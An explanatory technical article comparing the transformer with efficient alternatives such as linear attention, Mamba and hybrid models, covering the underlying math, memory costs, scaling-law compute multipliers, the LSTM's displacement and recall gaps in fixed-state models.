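# State-space models and other near-parity alternatives to the transformer

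## What the alternatives change and how closeness to the transformer is measured

The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, is the neural-network design behind most large language models. Its central component, attention, relates each word of a text to all the words before it, which takes a lot of computation when texts are long. Since 2020 researchers have proposed replacements that need less computation, including linear attention, RWKV and Mamba. These keep a running summary of the text instead of the full record that attention keeps. Several have come close to the transformer in quality.

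As of December 2026, no leading model with a public architecture runs on such summaries alone. Hybrid models have fared much better. They keep attention in some of their layers (the processing steps stacked inside the network) and use a method that needs less computation in the rest. Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. According to Qwen's model card, it has 60 layers, with three layers that use such a method before each attention layer. Kimi (2026), the model team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on a layer named Kimi Delta Attention, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) identifies as the linear part of a hybrid. The newest small models from the American non-profit Ai2, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026, are also hybrids.

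In *The End of Transformers?*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the alternatives and found none among the top ten models on a public leaderboard in July 2025. They expected that the alternatives would not compete at the frontier for the foreseeable future. Kimi K3 appeared a year after that leaderboard check.

The pure designs may have stalled while the mixtures succeeded because the transformer's head start protected it, or because the pure designs are worse. Which explanation is right also matters to people who hope to build an interpretable challenger, an architecture whose internal computation humans can understand, because it would have to beat the transformer too.

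### Attention and its running costs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The training loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.39 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-2.39}$, or about 9%.

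Full attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. For each token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a token offers for matching, and the value carries the content. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, the output at position $t$ is

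$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{s_{t,j}}},\qquad s_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}$$

The layer takes the dot product of the current query with each key up to the current position to get a score for each pair. It divides the scores by the square root of $d$, the length of a key, because very large scores would make learning stall. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. The condition $i\le t$ excludes later tokens. In practice, a layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and the original transformer used eight.

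Attention compares every token with every earlier token, so the work for a text of $n$ tokens grows with $n^2$. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes about $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer about $n d^2$, where $d$ now stands for the width of the whole layer. By this estimate, attention takes fewer operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$. That was usually true in 2017, when the task was translating sentences and the layers were 512 numbers wide. Qwen3.5's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, and a text of 32,000 tokens, which is modest today, makes $n$ about eight times $d$.

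The computation required also depends on whether the model is processing existing text or generating new text. During training, and when the model processes a user's prompt, all the tokens are already available, so the hardware can process every position at once. This parallelism was a main reason to prefer the transformer to the recurrent networks of its day. Generation has to go one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at each step, the model stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with the text, and the model has to read all of it to generate each new token.

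### Linear attention

The exponential is what forces the model to keep every key. It locks query and key together inside one nonlinear function, so no part of the sum can start before the query is known, and the query comes last. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product of two factors, one computed from the query and the other from the key. The simplest version drops the exponential and the denominator altogether:

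$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i^\top q_t)\,v_i$$

The bracket is a single number, so it can move behind $v_i$. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the query can then come out of the sum:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}v_i k_i^\top\Big)q_t$$

What remains in the large bracket contains no query. It is a matrix, the recurrent state $S_t$, and the model can build it up as it reads:

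$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

Each token adds one matrix to the state, and each output takes one multiplication, so the millionth token takes as much computation as the tenth. Training can still run in parallel, unlike in older recurrent networks, because all tokens of a training text are known in advance. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, use a similar update, derived from linear dynamical systems, the equations engineers use for physical systems that change over time.

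When keys overlap, the model can no longer retrieve each value exactly. In an invented example, keys have two entries and values are single numbers. The model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under the key (0, 1). The state is then (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing the value 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), adds (6, 8) to the state, which becomes (11, 11). The same query now returns 11 instead of 5, because the third key overlaps with the first and adds 6 to the result. At most $d$ keys with $d$ entries each can avoid all overlap.

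Restoring the denominator helps only a little. The query matches the three keys with strengths 1, 0 and 0.6, and the weighted average of the values is 6.9. Making the query ten times longer doesn't change this average, because all the weights grow by the same factor. Under softmax, the longer query gives scores of 10, 0 and 6 (leaving out the square root), the exponential greatly magnifies the differences between them, and the result is 5.09. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lack of sharpness and the growing interference between stored pairs as the main drawbacks of linear attention. The method can't reproduce softmax exactly because, as Katharopoulos and colleagues point out, splitting the exponential into a query factor and a key factor would take infinitely many dimensions.

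The early versions were less accurate as a result. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, recalls many such papers in the early 2020s but no leading open model that used their methods. Newer layers such as Gated DeltaNet fade old entries and correct what the state already holds before adding to it, which reduces the interference without enlarging the state.

The size of the state still limits how much a layer can recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to memorise random pairs of tokens and return the second token of each pair when shown the first. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. This is a problem for the whole family, because a small state is what makes these layers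 efficient.

### Memory at 32,000 tokens

How much memory the alternatives save depends on which form of attention they are compared with. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model after 32,768 tokens, at two bytes per number. In ordinary multi-head attention, each of 32 heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token, so the cache takes 512 MiB. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, and with eight sets the cache shrinks to 128 MiB. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps 30 matrices of 96 by 192 numbers, which take 1.05 MiB however long the text is.

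That is a factor of 485 against the first kind of attention and 121 against the second, so a good part of the saving was available without giving up attention. The grouped-query layer needs 4 KiB per token, so the entire recurrent state uses as much memory as about 270 cached tokens. For a short question, the recurrent layer therefore needs more memory than the grouped-query layer. At a million tokens, the grouped-query layer needs about 4 GiB, while the recurrent layer still needs 1.05 MiB.

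The main designs can be lined up by how much of the earlier text stays available word for word, from all of it at the top to none at the bottom:

| Layer | What it keeps | What each new token consults | Memory at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Keys and values of all tokens | All of them | 512 MiB, or 128 MiB in grouped-query form |
| Sparse attention | Usually the same | A selected subset | Usually about the same |
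| Sliding-window attention | Keys and values of the most recent tokens | All tokens in the window | 16 MiB for a grouped-query window of 4,096 tokens |
| Recurrent layer | A fixed-size state | The state | 1.05 MiB for Gated DeltaNet |

A model is a stack of such layers. If F stands for full attention, W for a sliding window and R for a recurrent layer, a plain transformer is FFFF, a pure recurrent model is RRRR, and the common hybrid is RRRF, repeated to the top of the stack. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes a second kind of hybrid in recent use, which has windows in place of full attention, and tests it as RRRRRW. This hybrid's memory stays constant as the text grows, but none of its layers has an exact record of text from far back.

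Transformers and their alternatives are less distinct than their names suggest. Olmo 3, the transformer that Merrill and colleagues compare with their hybrid, itself uses the WWWF pattern, in which three sliding-window attention layers are followed by one full-attention layer.

The factor of 121 is also misleading for an RRRF model. Four grouped-query layers need 512 MiB in total, while three recurrent layers and one attention layer need 131 MiB, about a quarter as much. The attention layer accounts for 128 MiB of that, so making the recurrent layers smaller still would save at most about 3 MiB.

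### From a loss difference to a compute multiplier

Papers on new architectures usually report a loss, and the differences tend to look trivial. To see what they are worth, one needs a rule for how loss falls as training grows. The usual one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Researchers fit $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results of many training runs. Training compute is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations.

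Take two invented models of the same size, and let the first two terms add up to 2.00 nats for both. After a trillion tokens the transformer's data term is 0.20 and the challenger's is 0.18. The losses are 2.20 and 2.18, less than 1% apart. With $\beta=0.25$, the challenger reaches 2.20 after a fraction $x$ of the trillion tokens, where

$$0.18\,x^{-0.25}=0.20,\qquad x=0.9^4\approx 0.66$$

The challenger needs about 660 billion tokens, and therefore about a third less compute, which gives a compute multiplier of $1/0.66$, or 1.5. If it had been 0.02 nats worse instead, it would have needed 46% more compute to catch up, so a model "within 0.02 nats of a transformer" can need substantially more compute to match it.

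Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the multiplier as $f(C)$, where the old method with compute $C$ performs as well as the new one with $C/f(C)$. They write it as a function of $C$ because it can change with scale. In their experiments, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM, the recurrent network it displaced, grew with the scale of training, while most later refinements of the transformer brought the same gain at every scale tested. A multiplier from a small experiment may therefore overstate or understate the gain in a large run.

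The fits in *Olmo Hybrid* show this amplification. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, Merrill and colleagues found $B=94.9$ for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a ratio of 1.13. Their formula for the required tokens raises this ratio to the power $1/\beta$, so the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid if everything else were equal. They therefore understate the saving when they describe a $k$-fold cut in $B$ as a $k$-fold saving of resources.

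### Equal loss, equal scores and equal serving cost

In this literature, near-parity with a transformer means similar quality after training on the same data with the same compute. This definition doesn't specify a test of quality or account for the resources needed to run the model.

Average loss can hide a serious weakness. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, four with different linear-attention layers and one with softmax attention. On ordinary tokens, the linear models' losses ranged from 0.02 nats lower to 0.04 nats higher than the softmax model's. On tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text, such as the second half of an unusual name, their losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher. When the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, the gap was 0.33 nats for Kimi Delta Attention and 0.46 for DeltaNet, an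 older relative.

Such tokens made up 1.7% of the text, so a deficit of 0.22 nats on them changes the average loss by less than 0.004 nats, too little to notice in a table of losses. But a user who asks for a figure from page three of a long contract needs the model to predict these tokens well.

Benchmark scores can also hide differences between models. In one test, Lindqvist and Orvieto used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, and replaced the answer in each document with a different one, so that a model had to rely on the document. When asked the original question, the softmax model gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and the Kimi Delta Attention model 14.4%, which looks like parity. When prompted with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, they gave it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time. The gap grew from 2 points to 13.5, although the models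 and documents were the same.

The size of an advantage can also depend on whether it is measured by loss or by benchmark scores. Olmo Hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 49% fewer. The transformer therefore needed about 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the same loss and almost twice as many to reach the same score.

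Serving cost is a separate matter because it depends on how people use the model. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* cites earlier work in which linear attention processes text faster than softmax attention only from about 8,000 tokens upwards, so a service that answers short questions would gain little. Serving cost also depends on the software. Many requests begin with text that the server has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, and prefix caching lets it reuse that work. This is simple with a KV cache, because each token has its own entries and the server can reuse the entries up to any point. A recurrent state blends all the tokens together, so the server must have saved a copy at the right point. Kimi acknowledged that its new layer made conventional prefix caching difficult, and wrote an implementation for vLLM, a widely used open-source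 serving program.

A laboratory weighs these measures together. If it expects to serve a model to millions of people, it might reasonably accept a compute multiplier slightly below one in exchange for cheaper generation. A laboratory that sells long coding sessions might reject an architecture with lower loss if its recall was worse.

### Incumbency or inferiority

The first explanation for the failure of pure recurrent models is incumbency. Engineers have spent years developing fast attention code, serving software and training recipes, and they know how transformers go wrong. Fichtl and colleagues argue that this maturity makes switching costly. Merrill and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether even hybrids justify the cost and risk of a change. If incumbency is the main cause, a rival design could match or moderately outperform the transformer and still not replace it.

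The other explanation is that pure recurrent models are worse at something users need. A state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ histories, so the model must lose some detail from a long enough text, regardless of training.

But the counting argument doesn't establish whether the limit matters at practical sizes, and the evidence is mixed. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer, with the same state size as in their language models, on recall alone. It recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens, so ordinary training had evidently left much of that capacity unused. In a second experiment, during the last fifth of a language model's training, they repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Together, these changes closed the gap in long-distance recall with a normally trained softmax model,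 but slightly increased general loss.

This gives some support to the idea that transformers lead partly because they are the established architecture, since a recipe that suits them may hide what a rival can do. The support is limited because the models were small and the softmax model they caught up with had not received the same treatment. A layer that needs special training to learn what attention learns from ordinary text is also arguably worse.

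The clearest evidence would come from training each design at large scale, with equal data and compute and a recipe tuned to each. If the recurrent model lost, that would show it was inferior. If it won and laboratories still ignored it, it would be hard to deny that they favored the transformer because it was already established. Such runs are expensive and therefore rare, so most of the evidence has to come from what laboratories have done.

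The Chinese company MiniMax released a large model with linear attention in 2025, then went back to regular attention for the next one. According to Raschka, its team blamed poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. This reversal is especially informative because the company had already switched, so inertia is a poor explanation for it. Immature software may still have played a part.

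The design of the hybrids also suggests that the transformer's head start is not the only reason attention persists. Qwen3.5's developers had already built and trained recurrent layers at scale, so the head start did not force them to keep full attention in every fourth layer. Raschka gives the likely reason they kept it, which is that a fixed-size memory is a bottleneck and some layers have to get around it. Recurrent layers replaced the other three-quarters of the usual attention layers in that model, so the head start cannot have been much of a barrier to using them.

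"Attention Is All You Need", which proposed the transformer, described recurrent networks as the firmly established state of the art in language modelling and translation. The transformer replaced them even though the existing software, training recipes and engineering experience favoured recurrent networks.

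## How the transformer displaced the LSTM

The transformer displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. By 2016, large companies depended on it. That year, Google Translate switched to GNMT, a system with eight LSTM layers to read a sentence and eight more to write its translation. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues report in *TPU v4* (2023) that recurrent networks made up 29% of the work on TPUs, Google's AI chips, in July 2016. The LSTM was the most popular kind of recurrent network, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017).

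### Why the LSTM trained slowly

An LSTM layer keeps a memory $c_t$ and an output $h_t$, both lists of numbers of fixed length, and updates them at every token:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and $g_t$ is the new content. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much old memory stays, how much new content goes in, and how much of the memory the layer passes on.

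An LSTM layer computes its gates and new content from the current token and its own previous output, $h_{t-1}$, so it can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499, even in training, when the whole text is available. Basic linear attention avoids this because what a token adds to the state doesn't depend on the previous state.

For a text of $n$ tokens, a recurrent layer needs about $n$ successive steps, while an attention layer needs a constant number. GPUs and TPUs do thousands of multiplications at once, and an LSTM can't use them fully because it processes a text token by token. Engineers can use more of the hardware by processing many texts at once, but as Vaswani and colleagues point out, memory limits how many fit, especially when the texts are long. They also expected attention to learn long-distance relations more easily. In an LSTM, information from 500 tokens back has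 to survive 500 updates, whereas attention can access it in one step.

### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks and compared it with published results, including GNMT's. The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation's. The table gives training compute in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. An ensemble combines several trained models.

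| System | English–German BLEU | Compute | English–French BLEU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 180 | 41.2 | 1,100 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

On English–German, the base transformer beat a single GNMT model by 2.7 points with a seventh of the compute. On English–French, the base transformer scored below the single GNMT model, but the big transformer beat it by 1.9 points with a sixth of the compute. (The paper's running text gives the big transformer a lower English–French score, 41.0, which would put it just below the GNMT ensemble.) On one machine with eight GPUs, the base model trained in 12 hours and the big model in three and a half days.

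The compute figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and a typical speed for each type of GPU. Because they measure hardware time, they include the capacity an LSTM leaves idle, which is sensible for anyone paying for the hardware. But the transformer's advantage in this comparison also reflects everything else that had changed since GNMT, including better training methods.

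### A retuned LSTM and the translation hybrids

About a year after the transformer appeared, an LSTM system slightly surpassed it in translation quality. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) at Google tried to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training methods. They started from GNMT, rearranged the encoder's layers, and added techniques that had arrived with newer designs. They used several attention heads instead of one, rescaled the numbers inside each layer to keep training stable, and had all GPUs update the model in step. The resulting system, RNMT+, scored 28.5 on English–German against 27.9 for the big transformer, and 41.0 against 40.7 on English–French.

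However, the LSTM-based RNMT+ took more GPU time to train. On English–French, both models took about five days, but RNMT+ ran on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16, so RNMT+ used twice the GPU time. On English–German it used about 1.7 times as much. RNMT+ left more of its hardware idle. It needed 10% fewer operations per example than the big transformer, but each GPU processed 30 examples a second instead of 50, so it did only about 54% as much useful arithmetic per second.

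RNMT+ also combined recurrence with attention, which it used, like GNMT before it, to look back at the source sentence. It lost 0.6 points when Chen and colleagues removed the extra attention heads. Their result is good evidence that recurrent layers could still compete on translation quality, but only alongside attention.

They then combined the two designs. A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. On English–French, a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.1, which was 1.2 points higher than an LSTM encoder with a transformer decoder (39.9), though its lead over RNMT+ was too small to mean much. Adding transformer layers on top of an LSTM encoder raised the score to 41.7.

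Google Translate also adopted a mixture. Caswell and Liang (2020) announced in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that a model with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder had replaced GNMT. Google's experiments had suggested that most of the transformer's quality gain came from the encoder, and the recurrent decoder was much faster at inference. The decoder benefits from a fixed-size state because it has to write one token at a time, whereas the encoder can process the whole source sentence at once. Today's hybrids benefit from a fixed-size state in the same way, but they mix the two kinds of layer within a single stack.

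The new Translate models gained 5 BLEU points on average across more than 100 languages. Caswell and Liang changed the training data and methods at the same time, so the architecture's contribution to the gain is unknown.

### Where in the text the LSTM fell behind

Language modelling was a harder test for the LSTM than translation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same context length, normally 1,024 tokens, and compared models of equal parameter count. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

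A fixed-size memory would produce this pattern, since early tokens have little history to remember. It may also explain why RNMT+ did so well. Translation models worked on single sentences (Chen and colleagues assumed 50 tokens when they counted operations), and RNMT+ could use attention to look back at the source. A plain LSTM processing a long document has neither advantage. So the transformer's lead probably grew as researchers moved from translating sentences to modelling long texts, even without changes to either design.

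Two years after the transformer appeared, *Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019) challenged its lead over the LSTM. Merity added one attention head to an LSTM and came fairly close to the best results on enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text byte by byte. Training took about a day on a single GPU, without intensive tuning. Merity argued that the field might have developed differently if researchers had fixed on a slightly different early result, so the transformer may owe its lead to incumbency. But because Merity's model also needed attention, it is better evidence for hybrids than for the LSTM on its own.

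### Estimates of the compute multiplier

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the transformer's advantage from historical results. The paper fitted a scaling law to 103 transformers and 127 other models, largely recurrent networks. In this law, the transformer lowers the reducible loss (the part that more training can remove) by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%, which is equivalent to training with 7.2 times the compute (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). Because a fixed percentage implies a nearly constant compute multiplier, this estimate cannot show whether the advantage grew with scale.

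Gundlach and colleagues could test for growth because they trained both designs at a range of sizes. With $C$ for training compute and an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, they fitted

$$L_{\text{transformer}}=1.9+86.2\,C^{-0.093},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so the LSTM needs an increasing multiple of the transformer's compute to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives a multiplier proportional to $C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's compute. The multiplier therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in $C$. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 7.9 for a loss of 5.3 nats and at 29 for 4.4 nats. Extrapolating the curves gives about 77 at 2017 compute levels and, for an early style of transformer, 352 at 2023 levels.

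The last number is not very reliable. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times larger than the budgets of the experiments behind the curves. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated all algorithmic progress up to 2023, most of which they credit to the transformer. Their estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

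The set-up also had biases in both directions. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably favored the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers on later tokens. But researchers have studied how to scale transformers far more than LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap.

They also compare their figure of 77 with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, whose own estimate is 7.2. The 60-fold figure apparently comes from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which Ho and colleagues cite for a factor of 61 between the transformer and a 2014 translation model. A gain of roughly sevenfold or more over the LSTM systems of the time seems well supported, and it probably grows with scale. But on short sentences, the transformer needed about half the GPU time of an LSTM with attention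 and modern training.

The account above concerns the LSTM of the 2010s. *ParaRNN* (2025) presents a way to train adapted LSTMs in parallel. The method guesses the layer's outputs at every position, then corrects all the guesses together using Newton's method for solving equations. About three rounds of correction are enough, and the number of successive steps in each round grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore takes roughly 30 successive steps instead of 1,024.

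In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer, Hochreiter and colleagues (2025) studied a redesigned LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that it reached lower loss than transformers for the same compute. An average loss can hide weak recall, so this doesn't establish that the new design is as useful as a transformer. But it suggests that the slow improvement in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments was specific to the old LSTM rather than common to recurrent models.

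### What made the switch easy

The LSTM lasted longer in products than in research. In February 2020, recurrent networks made up 29% of the work on one of Google's chips for running trained models, about the same as transformers, according to Jouppi and colleagues. By October 2022, they accounted for 2% of training on TPUs, and transformers for 57%. Comparing the two years exaggerates the drop, because the first figure covers models in service and the second covers training, where new architectures appear sooner. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the recurrent share of training in 2026 below 0.5% and the transformer share at 74%.

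Trying the transformer took little compute. The two main models in the 2017 paper had 65 million and 213 million parameters, and a team with one eight-GPU machine could train either within a week. A laboratory testing a competing design at the size of Kimi K3 today has to train a model about 13,000 times as large as the larger 2017 model.

The switch also required little new software or hardware. Attention ran on matrix-multiplication code that engineers had already optimised, and translation teams knew attention from GNMT. Google didn't have to redesign its chips, and its 2025 training chip still has the basic layout of TPU v2, which it deployed in 2017 when LSTMs were in wide use. If anything, the existing hardware favoured the transformer, because chips built for large matrix multiplications suit a design that processes all tokens at once. Any challenger to the transformer now has to compete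 with mature attention code and serving software.

The transformer also gave teams switching from GNMT both better quality and faster training. Google kept the recurrent network in the decoder, where the transformer didn't offer both advantages. Vaswani and colleagues based their case for the transformer on translation quality and training compute, and mentioned only as a side benefit that attention might make models more interpretable.

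The transformer displaced the LSTM even though the LSTM was the established architecture. But the transformer's lead over GNMT was so large, and switching took so little effort, that this case doesn't show how small a lead would have been enough.

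## Mamba: parity in small models and a recall gap in larger ones

By 2023 the transformer was the established design, and recurrent networks were being proposed as alternatives. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, presented a state-space model that trains in parallel, like a transformer, and generates text from a fixed-size state, like an LSTM. They described it as the first model of its kind to reach transformer quality in language. Small versions did so on most standard tests, but fell short on tests that require exact recall of something earlier in the text.

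### From a state-space layer to Mamba

A state-space layer starts from the two equations of a linear dynamical system:

$$h'(t)=A\,h(t)+B\,x(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,h(t)$$

In a leaking water tank, for example, the input $x$ is the inflow, the state $h$ is the water level, and a negative $A$ means a fuller tank drains faster. $B$ sets how strongly the input changes the state, and $C$ turns the state into the output $y$.

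Text arrives one token at a time, so the layer divides time into steps of length $\Delta$:

$$h_t=e^{\Delta A}h_{t-1}+\Delta B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

With $A=-1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, each step keeps about 90% of the state, so after 100 tokens less than 0.01% of the original content is left. With $\Delta=0.001$, 90% is left after 100 tokens, but each new token adds very little.

Early state-space models such as S4 used the same $\Delta$, $A$, $B$ and $C$ for every token. An earlier token's influence on the output therefore depended only on how far back it was, and the layer could process a whole text quickly by sliding one fixed pattern of weights along it. But the layer can't keep a name and skip the filler words around it, because it treats them alike. Gu and Dao tested this with a task that requires a model to copy certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A model with S4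 layers reached 18.3% accuracy.

Mamba computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the current token, which Gu and Dao call selection. In the simplest case, the update becomes

$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. If $g_t$ is 0.001 for a filler word, the state hardly changes. If it is 0.95 for a name, the name replaces almost everything in the state. Putting selection into the S4 model raised its accuracy on the copying task to 97.0%, and the complete Mamba design reached 99.8%.

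This is a gate like the LSTM's, but it doesn't depend on the layer's own previous output. Each update has the form $h\mapsto ah+b$, with $a$ and $b$ available for all tokens at once. Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

$$a_2(a_1h+b_1)+b_2=(a_1a_2)\,h+(a_2b_1+b_2)$$

The hardware can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds in this procedure, called a parallel scan, grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

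The remaining problem was memory traffic. The states for all positions take up many times more space than the layer's inputs and outputs, and moving them in and out of a GPU's main memory would take longer than the arithmetic. Gu and Dao's code computes the states inside the GPU's small, fast memory and writes only the outputs back. It recomputes the states when they are needed again during training.

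Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 (2024) simplified the layer so that it could use the matrix-multiplication units of a GPU. In each head, a single number $\alpha_t$ now fades the entire state:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\gamma_t\,x_tB_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_tC_t$$

This is linear attention with decay. $B_t$ acts as the key, $x_t$ as the value and $C_t$ as the query, while $\gamma_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes the new key-value pair.

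### The evidence for parity

Gu and Dao compared Mamba with transformers in two sets of language modelling experiments, both on the Pile, a public collection of text. In the first, they trained models of about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and Mamba matched the loss of a strong transformer recipe based on Meta's Llama and Google's PaLM. In the second, they trained Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and compared them with existing open models, mainly Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data with the same tokenizer and number of tokens.

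The largest Mamba model averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and science questions. The Pythia model of the same size averaged 59.1%, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia averaged 61.7%. Gu and Dao also measured Mamba's generation throughput at five times that of similar-sized transformers.

The claim of parity is weaker at about 3 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, because no transformer was trained with the stronger recipe at the larger size. The benchmark questions were also short, so they hardly tested whether a model could find information in a long document.

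### Where small models fell behind

In *Zoology*, released the same month as Mamba, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) examined where earlier attention-free designs lost to transformers. They trained 17 models on the same data and singled out the tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text but rare in the training data. These made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss). Among models of about 360 million parameters, RWKV predicted the other tokens slightly better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 10.51 against 10.62, but it did worse on the repeated pairs, with 3.82 against 1.98.

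The designs in that analysis mostly mixed tokens by fixed rules, so selection might have removed the problem. A follow-up paper, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), included Mamba. The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Measure | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on repeated rare pairs (lower is better) | 1.74 | 1.96 |
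| Perplexity on other tokens (lower is better) | 8.10 | 8.29 |
| Common-sense questions, average | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| Finding facts in web pages (SWDE) | 42.0 | 25.9 |
| Finding facts in regulatory documents (FDA) | 73.2 | 12.9 |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 25.69 |

Mamba scored within a point of the transformer on common-sense questions, but the transformer found the right fact in the regulatory documents almost six times as often. Mamba generated text 26 times as fast as the transformer. In a separate recall task, Arora and colleagues found that larger recurrent states almost always improved accuracy. With the same amount of memory, Mamba recalled more accurately than the other existing designs they tested, but using less memory still reduced its recall.

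### Counting what a fixed state can hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying that applies to every model with a fixed-size state. If the state can take $M$ different values, the model can give at most $M$ different answers after reading a text. There are $D^L$ possible strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, so for a random string

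$$P(\text{correct copy})\le\frac{M}{D^L}$$

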